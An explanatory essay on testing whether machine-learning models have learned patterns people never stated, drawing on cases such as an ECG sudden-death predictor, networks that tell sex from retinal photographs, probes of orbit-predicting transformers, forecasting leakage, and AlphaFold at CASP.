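# Testing whether a model knows regularities its trainers have never articulated

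## What it means for a model to know something nobody has stated

A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples without anyone having to describe them first, so it may learn an *unstated regularity*, a true pattern in the world that, as far as anyone knows, no person has put into words. Testing for this is difficult because an ordinary test needs *ground truth*, meaning correct answers that do not depend on the model, and a pattern nobody has described has no ready-made set of answers. Researchers in medicine, molecular biology, physics and chess have mostly scored a model's predictions against real outcomes. Some have examined the computations inside the model, and a few have checked whether people can learn the pattern from it.

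A heart study from 2026 is a good example. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes how a team under Ziad Obermeyer, of the University of California, Berkeley, trained a neural network on electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The team had more than 440,000 recordings from roughly 180,000 patients in Sweden, matched to death certificates. The network classified about 2.2% of patients as high-risk. Their yearly rate of sudden cardiac death was 7%, compared with 4.6% among patients flagged by the standard ultrasound test. More than 86% of the network's high-risk patients had not been flagged by the ultrasound test.

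At that stage nobody could say what the network was responding to. Cardiologists had studied ECGs for a century without finding a reliable sign of this risk. The team then built a second network, which redrew a low-risk patient's trace step by step until the first network scored it as high-risk. Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a slight slurring in aVL, one of the leads (standard views of the heart) that an ECG records, was new to the medical literature. This was only part of the answer, because the team reports in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the sign visible to people is concentrated in aVL, while the information the network can use appears to be spread across all the leads.

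### Four situations

Trainers can be unaware of a pattern for different reasons. The simplest is that someone wrote the pattern down and the trainers never read it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so a model can answer correctly by recalling a fact from a textbook, even if that fact is new to the people who built the model.

The training data may also contain the facts that imply a regularity without stating the regularity itself. For example, one paper might report that a drug lowers the level of an enzyme, and another, in a different field, that low levels of the enzyme protect against a disease, but no one has connected the two. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which language models made such connections, inferring a fact from scattered hints in their training data and then applying it. A person who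 read both papers could make the same connection, and can check the model's conclusion.

Some patterns appear in people's behaviour but not in anything they write. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to give the rules. A model trained on experts' choices may likewise learn a rule that the experts follow but couldn't state. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, built an artificial version of this case. They invented 100 characters and gave each one five random weights for a certain kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, with one weight for floor area, another for ceiling height and so on. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data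 never included the weights. When the models later chose for the characters, the weights implied by their choices closely tracked the hidden ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experimenters could make this comparison because they had set the weights themselves, which is normally impossible with tacit knowledge because nobody has written down the rule.

The slurring in lead aVL is a different case, because no cardiologist is known to have acted on it before the study, even by instinct. When nobody knows a pattern in any form, human judgement cannot supply the ground truth, so in the Swedish data it had to come from the deaths.

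It is often hard to tell which of these situations applies, because nobody can read a whole training set. "Never described" can only mean that a search found nothing. A referee of the heart study described the novelty more cautiously than the press did, writing that the change in aVL "has not been discussed much before".

### Three senses of "know"

"Know", like "nobody has stated", is ambiguous. A model may know a pattern in the sense that it predicts correctly. It may also have an *internal representation* of the pattern, meaning that some of the numbers it computes between input and output track the pattern and its later steps can use them. Or it may be able to state the pattern, in words or as an equation. A model can have some of these abilities without the others because training usually rewards only outputs. Many different internal computations can produce the same outputs, and the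 one a network learns need not resemble the rule a scientist would write.

Planetary orbits illustrate this well because the underlying law is already known. Vafa's team trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R², the share of variation the predictions account for, was above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have been able to do this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers fitted formulas to its predictions, they got a different law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's.

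Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of this failure to the way the network received its data. Positions were divided into thousands of separate bins, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring bins are close together in space. They retrained transformers on continuous coordinates and examined them with a *probe*, a small classifier (or, as here, a linear fit) that learns to read a property from a model's internal representation. When a network received only the last two positions, the probe recovered the gravitational force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it received a hundred, the probe recovered force less accurately (about 0.9) but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse, the shape Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits before Newton explained them, almost exactly (about 0.998). The second network made better predictions, so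 ranking the two by accuracy would have favoured the one that represented force less accurately.

Neither network could write an equation. Liu and colleagues add that probing works only if the investigator knows in advance what to look for. Investigators can probe for Newton's law because they already know it, but this requirement is a serious obstacle when nobody has named the pattern. It helps explain why so many tests start from predictions.

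In language models, the gap between holding something and putting it into words can be measured. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models whose internals can be inspected on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. It compared how well two methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. One used the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, and the other used a probe on its internal representation. The probe did better by 40% on average, with the advantage ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. But the researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, and the method does not work where no such answers exist. This is a central worry in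 research on latent knowledge, meaning what a model holds but does not report.

A model's reports about itself may be partly right. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models that had learned to choose condos like Macbeth how much weight they gave each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights behind the actual choices at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after some training in accurate reporting. The original models, which had never seen the choices, gave reports that barely correlated at all, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. Still, 0.5 is well below the correlation of 0.84 or more for how well the same models had learned the rule. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several other studies in which language models' explanations systematically missed the factors that had determined their decisions.

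A model can also state a rule without being able to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even when the definition was right, they failed to produce a valid example in 40% of cases, and did equally badly at editing one. Their failure rate at sorting examples from non-examples was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. Whatever the exact rates, a model that defines a concept correctly may have learned only the definition.

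### What else could explain a correct prediction

Suppose that a model does predict well. The success may still owe nothing to the pattern of interest.

The most common problem is *leakage*, which is any route by which the answer, or a strong hint of it, reaches the model before the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields in which such errors affected 329 papers. They then reworked studies that predict civil wars, where complex models had appeared to far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper that made this claim had leakage. After the errors were corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. A reader could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone.

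The cleanest protection against leakage is to test the model on a *held-out future result*, a finding that did not exist or was not public while the model was in training. The result must come after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which no material entered its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) accordingly treats a question as clean if its answer emerges after the cutoff and as open to leakage otherwise.

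In practice the cutoff is blurry. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not as guarantees. Later stages of training can also bring in newer material. In their example, a version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They concede that the press had discussed the visit in October, so the model might have guessed. *OracleProto* (2026) adds that the effective cutoff can vary by topic. The model's release date is a safer bound, provided that nobody later updates the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.

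Waiting for the future takes months or years, so many researchers backtest instead. They ask a model questions about the past and try to confine it to what people knew at the time. Instructing the model to disregard later events fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. Search engines with date filters let newer pages through. The question itself can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in 2025 reusing a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the grader already has the answer can rule out "yes" without forecasting. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is not enough to measure leakage, since a model's legitimate knowledge also changes with distance from that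 date.

Memorised near-copies are a subtler problem, where the test item is new but closely resembles something in the training data. The Swedish ECG collection, for example, holds more than two recordings per patient on average. If a researcher divided such a collection by recording instead of by patient, the same heart could appear in both the training and test sets, and the network could score well by recognising it. Testing on future results does not solve this, because a new case may closely resemble an old one. Comparing the model with a *baseline* helps more. A baseline is a simple method whose score shows how much success is possible without special knowledge. For near-copies, a natural choice is a program that finds the most similar training example and repeats its answer. If the model cannot beat this program, its score is not evidence of any deeper knowledge.

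Baselines also help test for a *confound*, something that varies along with the pattern of interest and could explain the model's success instead. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that networks could tell patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believed to be impossible. The networks' AUC was above 0.95. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. To check whether the networks were using body build or disease, the team tried to predict race from those alone. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks also kept their accuracy when the team removed information on bone density, and when it trained them on images from a single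 hospital or a single type of machine.

This is strong evidence against the listed explanations, but it can't rule out one that nobody thought of. Gichoya and colleagues never found the cue, and they allow that a combination of features might account for part of the result. Medical imaging has similar puzzles, such as how networks tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina.

Obermeyer's team faced a similar suspicion, that its network simply recognised frail people. Such a network should predict deaths of every kind, but in the draft the referees saw, the team's network performed close to chance on deaths not caused by a disturbed heart rhythm. The team also tested the network on patients in the United States and Taiwan, to see whether it depended on something peculiar to Sweden. One referee was unconvinced by this comparison because the American data recorded dangerous rhythms instead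 of deaths, and the Taiwanese patients had all come to an emergency department. The team kept it, arguing that no single measure of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that success on several is reassuring.

A real signal may also turn out to be a known pattern under another name. A referee noted that the new sign in lead aVL tends to accompany left axis deviation, an ECG feature cardiologists already recognise, and asked how much the new sign adds. The *Peer Review File* records that the team estimated the two effects side by side and found that the new sign contributed about as much independent information as left axis deviation. The right baseline here is the best existing knowledge, which is harder to beat than guessing. The same baseline matters when a model predicts future events, because, as Paleka and colleagues warn, a language model may have read human forecasts of the event. It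 can then predict correctly, without any leak of the outcome, just by copying those forecasts.

### Twenty predictions and a hundred teams

That leaves luck. Suppose a model makes 20 predictions about results that do not yet exist, on questions where a guess succeeds 30% of the time. A guesser will get six right on average. The probability of exactly *k* hits is

C(20, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(20 − *k*),

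where C(20, *k*) counts the ways of choosing which *k* predictions come true. Adding this up for every *k* from 12 to 20 gives about 0.005. A guesser gets 12 or more hits roughly once in 200 attempts, so a score of 12 looks impressive.

Suppose 100 teams run the same kind of test, each with a model that knows nothing. The probability that none of them reaches 12 is 0.995^100, or about 0.6, so the chance that at least one team does is about 40%. If that team publishes and the other 99 move on to other projects, the literature will contain a one-in-200 result and no sign of the failures, even though nobody cheated. A similar problem arises when one team tries 100 prompts or scoring rules and writes up the best. Such attempts tend to resemble one another, which brings the chance below 40%, but it stays well above the reported 0.5% unless they are nearly identical.

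*Preregistration* means fixing and dating the predictions and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome. For a single team with one set of predictions and one rule, 0.005 is then the actual probability of succeeding by guessing. But when 100 teams run tests, one may still succeed by luck after preregistering honestly, so readers also need to see every registered test, including the failures. With full reporting, they can see that one success in 100 is consistent with luck, since guessing alone would produce about one success per two rounds of 100 tests. If all 100 models could really get 60% of such questions right, about 60 teams would reach 12 correct answers.

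Readers who cannot see the failures might demand a higher score instead, but that has a price:

| Score out of 20 | One guessing model | At least one of 100 guessing models | One model that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 4.8% | 99% | 87% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 40% | 60% |
| 14 or more | 0.03% | 2.6% | 25% |
| 15 or more | 0.004% | 0.4% | 13% |

Requiring 15 hits makes it very unlikely that even one of 100 teams passes by luck, but a model with real ability usually fails too. Asking the successful team for 20 new predictions works better. A guesser then again has a one in 200 chance of passing, while the capable model passes six times in ten.

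All these figures assume that the 20 predictions succeed or fail independently, but often they do not. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who faces an evenly balanced election, bets on one winner and makes every other political prediction consistent with that result. This forecaster looks brilliant half the time. Twenty predictions that depend on the same outcome in this way provide hardly more evidence than one.

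The heart study used a method similar to preregistration. While the paper was under review, Obermeyer told the journal's editor that the team had opened only 60% of its Swedish data. The team planned to retrain the network on that part, freeze it, and then reproduce the main results on the remaining 40%. Holding back data this way stops researchers from adjusting a model until the test comes out well. It is a weaker test than predicting deaths that have not yet happened, because outsiders must trust that the team did not look at the remaining data early.

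## Telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. These *fundus photographs* show three main landmarks: the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that branch out from it; and the macula, the area of sharpest vision, which lies to one side of the disc and has the fovea at its centre. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, based mainly at Google, trained a neural network to predict facts about patients from such photographs. They were interested in heart disease, and sex was only one of several traits they tried to predict. The prediction is easy to check because a patient's sex is on file, but no ophthalmologist could have explained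 how to make it.

The training data were about 1.8 million photographs of 284,335 people. Some came from UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers, and the rest from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The network had a standard image-recognition design called Inception-v3, with 22 million adjustable numbers, and the team averaged the outputs of ten trained copies. It then tested them on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 other EyePACS patients. These are the UK Biobank results, with a baseline that guesses at random or always gives the average value:

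| Trait | Measure | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | average error, years | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error, mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Body-mass index | average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

AUC stands for "area under the ROC curve". The network gives each photograph a score, and photographs above a chosen cutoff count as male. Lowering the cutoff catches more of the men but mislabels more of the women. The ROC curve plots the share of men caught against the share of women mislabelled at every possible cutoff, and the area under it summarises performance across all of them. Here, an AUC of 0.97 means that a random man's photograph gets a higher score than a random woman's 97% of the time. Accuracy, the share of photographs labelled correctly at one cutoff, is usually lower, but some later papers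 misreport this result as 97% accuracy.

The network's AUC for sex was also 0.97 in the EyePACS patients. For major cardiovascular events within five years, its AUC was 0.70, against 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Adding the network's prediction to SCORE did not raise SCORE's AUC, and age alone gave 0.66. This result is less of a discovery, because the network may have predicted these events largely by estimating age, sex and blood pressure. However, with only 105 events in the test group, a small extra contribution would be hard to detect.

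### Why doctors had no rule

Ophthalmologists have examined living retinas since the mid-1800s, but they had little reason to learn to tell a patient's sex from one, because they already know it and no diagnosis requires them to infer it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tested whether ophthalmologists had learned to anyway. The researchers showed 26 of them 100 pairs of photographs and asked which of each pair was male. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing, so they did not have even tacit knowledge of the difference. A group of 31 people who had never worked with such images scored 52.0%.

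Parts of the answer had already been published, however. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier imaging study that found women's eyeballs to be more rugby-ball-shaped than men's, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together. Someone who knew this could have predicted a visible difference between the sexes before any network found one.

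### Camera, clinic and disease

A network could also succeed without using anatomy. If one clinic saw mostly men and used an unusual camera, the network could learn to recognise the camera. EyePACS is open to this problem because its photographs came from more than 300 clinics and several camera models. UK Biobank is less open to it because it used the same camera model for everyone. Still, Poplin's team drew both test groups from the same two sources as its training data, so the tests could not show whether the network relied on something peculiar to those sources.

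More recent evidence makes the camera an unlikely explanation. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, trained networks on photographs from 18 German study centres that all used the same camera model and invited people at random from population registers. The networks identified sex with 84% accuracy. Dieck's group evened out the colour and contrast of UK Biobank images before training and still reached 82.9%, so the network did not need the original colours.

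Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on UK Biobank photographs with a Google service that requires no programming. Its AUC on UK Biobank photographs was 0.93, with an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Most of the drop came from the many Moorfields patients with disease at the fovea. Accuracy was 69.4% in those eyes and 85.4% in the others, which were more like the eyes the network had trained on. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned something specific to UK Biobank. The test was fairly easy, though. The Moorfields camera was a later model from the same manufacturer, both groups were British, and Korot's team could not rule out that some people were in both.

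Disease can also be a confound if men and women get different eye diseases. Delavari's group removed every photograph with a visible abnormality before training, and its network still performed better than chance. Scores are lower in ordinary hospital data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of patients in Bern and obtained an AUC of 0.80 (*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*).

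### The search for the cue

Poplin's team began with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for predictions of sex and reported that the optic disc was highlighted in 78% and the vessels in 71%. However, the team made the maps with smaller, less accurate networks trained for the purpose, which may not have used the same cues as the network that scored 0.97. Saliency maps also show only where a cue is, so a highlighted optic disc could mean that the network used the disc's size, shape, colour or edge, or the vessels crossing it.

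Dieck's group used a more direct method, covering one small part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recording how the network's score changed. In 120 photographs, covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80%, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half. Colleagues had wondered, half-jokingly, whether the network was picking up traces of mascara or eyelashes, but the strong effect at the disc makes this less likely. The group also tested whether the network was using a pattern that might arise in the retina because women's cells each switch off one of their two X chromosomes. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so should lack the pattern, but the network classified 33 of 36 photographs of them as female.

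Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets*, narrowed the search by using a BagNet, a network that scores many small patches of an image separately and averages the results. A BagNet cannot use the arrangement of distant parts, yet it did as well as Inception-v3. The task can therefore be done well without long-range measurements, such as the distance from the optic disc to the fovea. Patches from the disc gave mostly evidence for "male" and patches from the macula mostly evidence for "female", but the researchers could not say what in the patches was responsible.

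To identify features rather than just locations, Delavari's group altered photographs to make its network score them as more male or more female, much as the heart researchers had done with ECGs. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more sharply defined disc. The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses, for example that men's vessels have more branches. They then measured all 14 features on 100 new photographs. Nine differed between the sexes, and five of those nine differed again in another 400 photographs. Men had more branches, more branching points, a greater total length of vessels, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the disc.

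Testing the hypotheses twice on separate photographs guards well against chance findings. But the 400 photographs came from only 297 people, and the statistical test treated a person's two eyes as independent. The two differences that only just passed are less certain than the other three. The darker ring has some independent support from a study done before the network study, in which a Japanese group led by Takehiro Yamashita compared about 40 measurements in men and women and also found colour differences around the disc.

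All five differences are small. Men had 351 branches on average and women 335, with a typical spread of about 60 within each sex. If the measurements follow a bell curve, any one of the five would identify the male photograph in a pair only 55–58% of the time.

### Teaching people to do it

If researchers have found real cues, people who learn them should improve. Delavari's group gave its ophthalmologists and novices a lesson of about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the new features followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists chose correctly in 65.9% of pairs and the novices in 66.2%. Years of looking at retinas gave no advantage. (Researchers have since tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts taken from a program in a similar way.)

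Choosing the male photograph from a pair is the task that AUC describes, so these percentages can be compared with the network's AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people had absorbed everything the researchers had extracted from the network. But every group that practised with feedback had first been told about the cues, so part of the improvement may have come from other cues that people picked up for themselves during practice. The size of the gain makes this plausible. The five measured differences would together give only about 65% even if they were independent, and they are not, because three of them describe the same vessels.

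An earlier attempt at teaching was less successful. Dieck's group put a quiz online that taught people a single cue, the angle between two veins leaving the disc. People practiced on 50 photographs and then judged 50 one at a time. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. Judging single photographs is harder than comparing pairs, but that explains only part of the difference, since 66% on pairs corresponds to roughly 61% on single photographs.

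### How much of the accuracy the named cues recover

The best estimate comes from measuring the cues by computer. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) took 42 measurements of each of 1,653 healthy eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. They measured the angles of the vessels, the shape of the disc and the colours around it and at the fovea, then combined the measurements in a simple statistical model. The AUC was 0.80, and the same approach had given 0.78 in young adults. Women's discs were more oval, with a greener tint around them, and their vessels were closer to the fovea.

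Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50 and Poplin's network reached 0.97, so the named cues account for a little under two thirds of the network's improvement over guessing. This is a rough figure because the studies used different people and cameras, and the amount of training data differed even more. An earlier version of the Delavari study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), compares published networks, whose AUC rises steadily with the size of the training set. One group that trained on 1,746 photographs reached only 0.72. The Japanese measurements did better than that with a similar number of eyes, so they seem to capture at least as much as a network can learn from a small collection, and the cues still unnamed are those a network needs a very large collection to find.

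For some diseases, measurements that people can name already work as well as a neural network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, matched a large pretrained retinal network on one public dataset using only measurements of the vessels and their surroundings. No one has done this for sex. The studies described here all relied on people to propose features, either from clinical knowledge or by looking at altered images. At the macula, for instance, Delavari's group measured only the blood vessels, because they had noticed no other difference there in the pictures. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal numbers into separate features, can supply candidate features without people having to propose them.

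### Bodies or images

The chest X-ray study by Gichoya's group raises the same question about race. Its first version, *Reading Race* (2021), by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, prompted a follow-up on retinas, *Not Color Blind* (2021). *Reading Race* reports that networks could still predict race from X-rays distorted so badly that experts could no longer make a diagnosis from them. Korot's network likewise identified sex correctly in about 77% of the 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade.

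The signal in these results could be a slight difference in tissue that affects the whole image and survives distortion, or a trace of how someone exposed or processed the image. The second possibility is a greater concern for race than for sex, because patients of different races often attend different hospitals with different equipment, whereas men and women mostly share them. Gichoya's group found that its networks kept their accuracy on images from one hospital or one type of machine, but this does not rule out an effect from settings that an operator changes from patient to patient.

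Retinal photographs show pigment, an obvious cue to race. *Not Color Blind* tried to remove that cue by reducing photographs of premature babies' retinas to maps of the blood vessels, some in pure black and white. A network could still predict the race that parents had reported. The maps discard most of the pigment, but a computer drew them from the original photographs, and pigment may affect which vessels it detects.

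Several findings suggest that the signal for sex comes from the body rather than the camera. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) reports that women's maculas are thinner than men's, even after allowing for the length of the eye. Munk's group raised its AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 by switching from photographs to three-dimensional scans, which record thickness directly. The measured cues also become more informative as children age. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* followed elementary school pupils, and Yamashita and colleagues give its results as 56.3% at an average age of eight and a half and 73.1% three years later. They suggest that sex hormones may be responsible, since puberty begins around then. A quirk of the camera is unlikely to produce this change. But this evidence concerns only cues that people have named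 and measured, and the rest of the network's signal could come from the body, the camera or both.

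## Protein structures predicted before they are published

Protein researchers can run a stricter test than the one for retinal networks, where each patient's sex is already on file before the test. A laboratory often works out a protein's structure some time before publishing it and can invite predictions in the meantime. Protein researchers have done this every two years since 1994.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Their order is the protein's *sequence*. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, the protein's *structure*. Sequences are cheap to read, but finding a structure by experiment can be slow and expensive. For people who make predictions, the protein folding problem is to work out the structure from the sequence.

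A protein chain is usually thought to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, so in principle anyone who could calculate the energy of every possible shape could pick out the right one (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022, *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*). In practice, the energy is hard to calculate accurately, and there are far too many possible shapes to check them all. Scientists knew the forces involved but had no workable rule for getting from a sequence to a structure. A network that predicts structures well has either learned such a rule from examples or found a way to do without one.

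### How CASP works

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests predictions of protein structures every two years. Its organisers ask experimenters for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not released. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* requires experimenters to keep their data out of papers, preprints and conference material until the predictions are in. The organisers release the proteins' sequences, and research groups typically have three weeks to return structures, while automatic servers have 72 hours, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The organisers publish every submission, so readers can take the failed predictions into account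 when judging whether a successful team was lucky.

The main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A computer lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and compares the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the largest percentage of these atoms that it can bring within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, and repeats the search for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

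GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is their average, 82.5. An atom that is 50 ångströms out lowers the score no more than one that is 9 out, so a single badly placed loop cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction. A prediction that scores above 50 usually has the overall fold right. Because experiments also have errors, the organisers had not expected anyone to score above about 90.

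### AlphaFold 2 and its successors

At CASP13, in 2018, neural networks had raised the best scores to around 60 even for the hardest proteins. Two years later, at CASP14, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2. The best predictions scored from about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest, and were above 90 for roughly two thirds of the 96 test items. AlphaFold 2 made most of these predictions, and other groups beat it on only four items, so luck cannot explain its lead.

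The predictions were good enough to raise doubts about some of the experiments. For one protein, the best predictions fitted part of the laboratory's raw measurements better than the laboratory's own structure did. Daniel Rigden, a CASP assessor, looked at 105 amino acids where good predictions and crystal experiments disagreed. Sixty-four lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural positions. The experimental structures used in CASP are independent of the models but imperfect, so a disagreement does not always count against the prediction.

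CASP16, held in 2024, is the latest round with a full published assessment. For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors missed no target's fold. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no gain in accuracy since 2022, probably because there was little room to improve. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2. Predictions of how several proteins fit together had improved greatly in 2022 but still fell short of experiments. For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, neural networks did no better than older methods.

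Predictions for CASP17 closed on September 11, 2026, and the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) page lists November 30 as the start of the conference on the results. The organisers chose categories where neural networks still do badly. As a rule of thumb, they told experimenters that a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably too easy to include. Because the organisers deliberately made the test harder, average scores from this round will be a poor measure of progress since 2024.

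Early news of the results comes from one of the winners, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to 毛 and 杨 (2026), reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the most promising structure. First place ranks the team against its competitors but does not show how close its predictions came to the experiments. DeepMind has broken up its AlphaFold team, and in August 2026 Randolph reported, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the system had largely done what the company built it to do. Others continue the work. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe a large open atlas of structures made with a newer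 program, ESMFold2.

### Reading structure from evolution

AlphaFold 2 first searches a database for sequences from related proteins and aligns them position by position in a *multiple sequence alignment*. The alignment contains indirect evidence about structure. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, and a mutation replaces one of them with a smaller one. This may leave a gap, and a second mutation that puts a larger amino acid opposite may then benefit the organism. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together, which is called *coevolution*. A program that detects coevolution can infer which parts of the chain are in contact. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structures of up to four related proteins as *templates*. It returns a predicted structure with confidence scores.

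AlphaFold 2 could therefore do very well at CASP without having learned any general rule for which shapes suit which sequences. It could infer the contacts from the alignment and fill in the rest from structures in its training data. It certainly depends on the alignment. When Roney and Ovchinnikov ran it on 133 proteins with neither an alignment nor a template, the average TM-score was 0.408. TM-score is another measure of structural similarity, on which 1 is a perfect match and anything below about 0.5 usually means that the fold is wrong.

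### The case for a learned energy function

Roney and Ovchinnikov nevertheless argue that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function. They propose that it can evaluate whether a given shape suits a given sequence, but cannot search through all the possible shapes. On this account, the alignment brings the search close to the right answer, and the network then makes small improvements by itself.

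If they are right, AlphaFold should be able to recognise a good structure without an alignment. To test this, they used a public collection of *decoys*, computer-made structures of varying quality, with thousands for each of 133 proteins. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy, entered as a template, and recorded its two confidence scores for the structure it produced. They multiplied the scores together, and then by the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output, because the scores applied to the output, which sometimes differed from the decoy.

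In early trials, AlphaFold was overconfident about a decoy if the template's sequence was nearly the same as the target's. It seemed to be relying on the matching sequence rather than the decoy's structure. To prevent this, Roney and Ovchinnikov replaced the template's sequence with blanks and removed nearly all of the side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. They also added an atom to every glycine, the only amino acid that lacks it, so that its absence would not reveal which amino acids were glycine.

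They then compared AlphaFold's ranking of the decoys with the true ranking, and did the same for two established methods:

| Method | Correlation with the true ranking | TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's confidence | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold could not fold these proteins without help, yet it judged other programs' attempts better than tools made for that purpose.

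One objection is that the 133 proteins already had known structures, so AlphaFold may have been trained on many of them. Its failure to produce those structures unaided does not rule this out, because recognising an answer can be easier than recalling it. Roney and Ovchinnikov's second test, on decoys from CASP14, is less open to this objection. For each protein, AlphaFold ranked the 150 best structures submitted by automatic servers, and its choices were better than those of every ranking method entered in that round.

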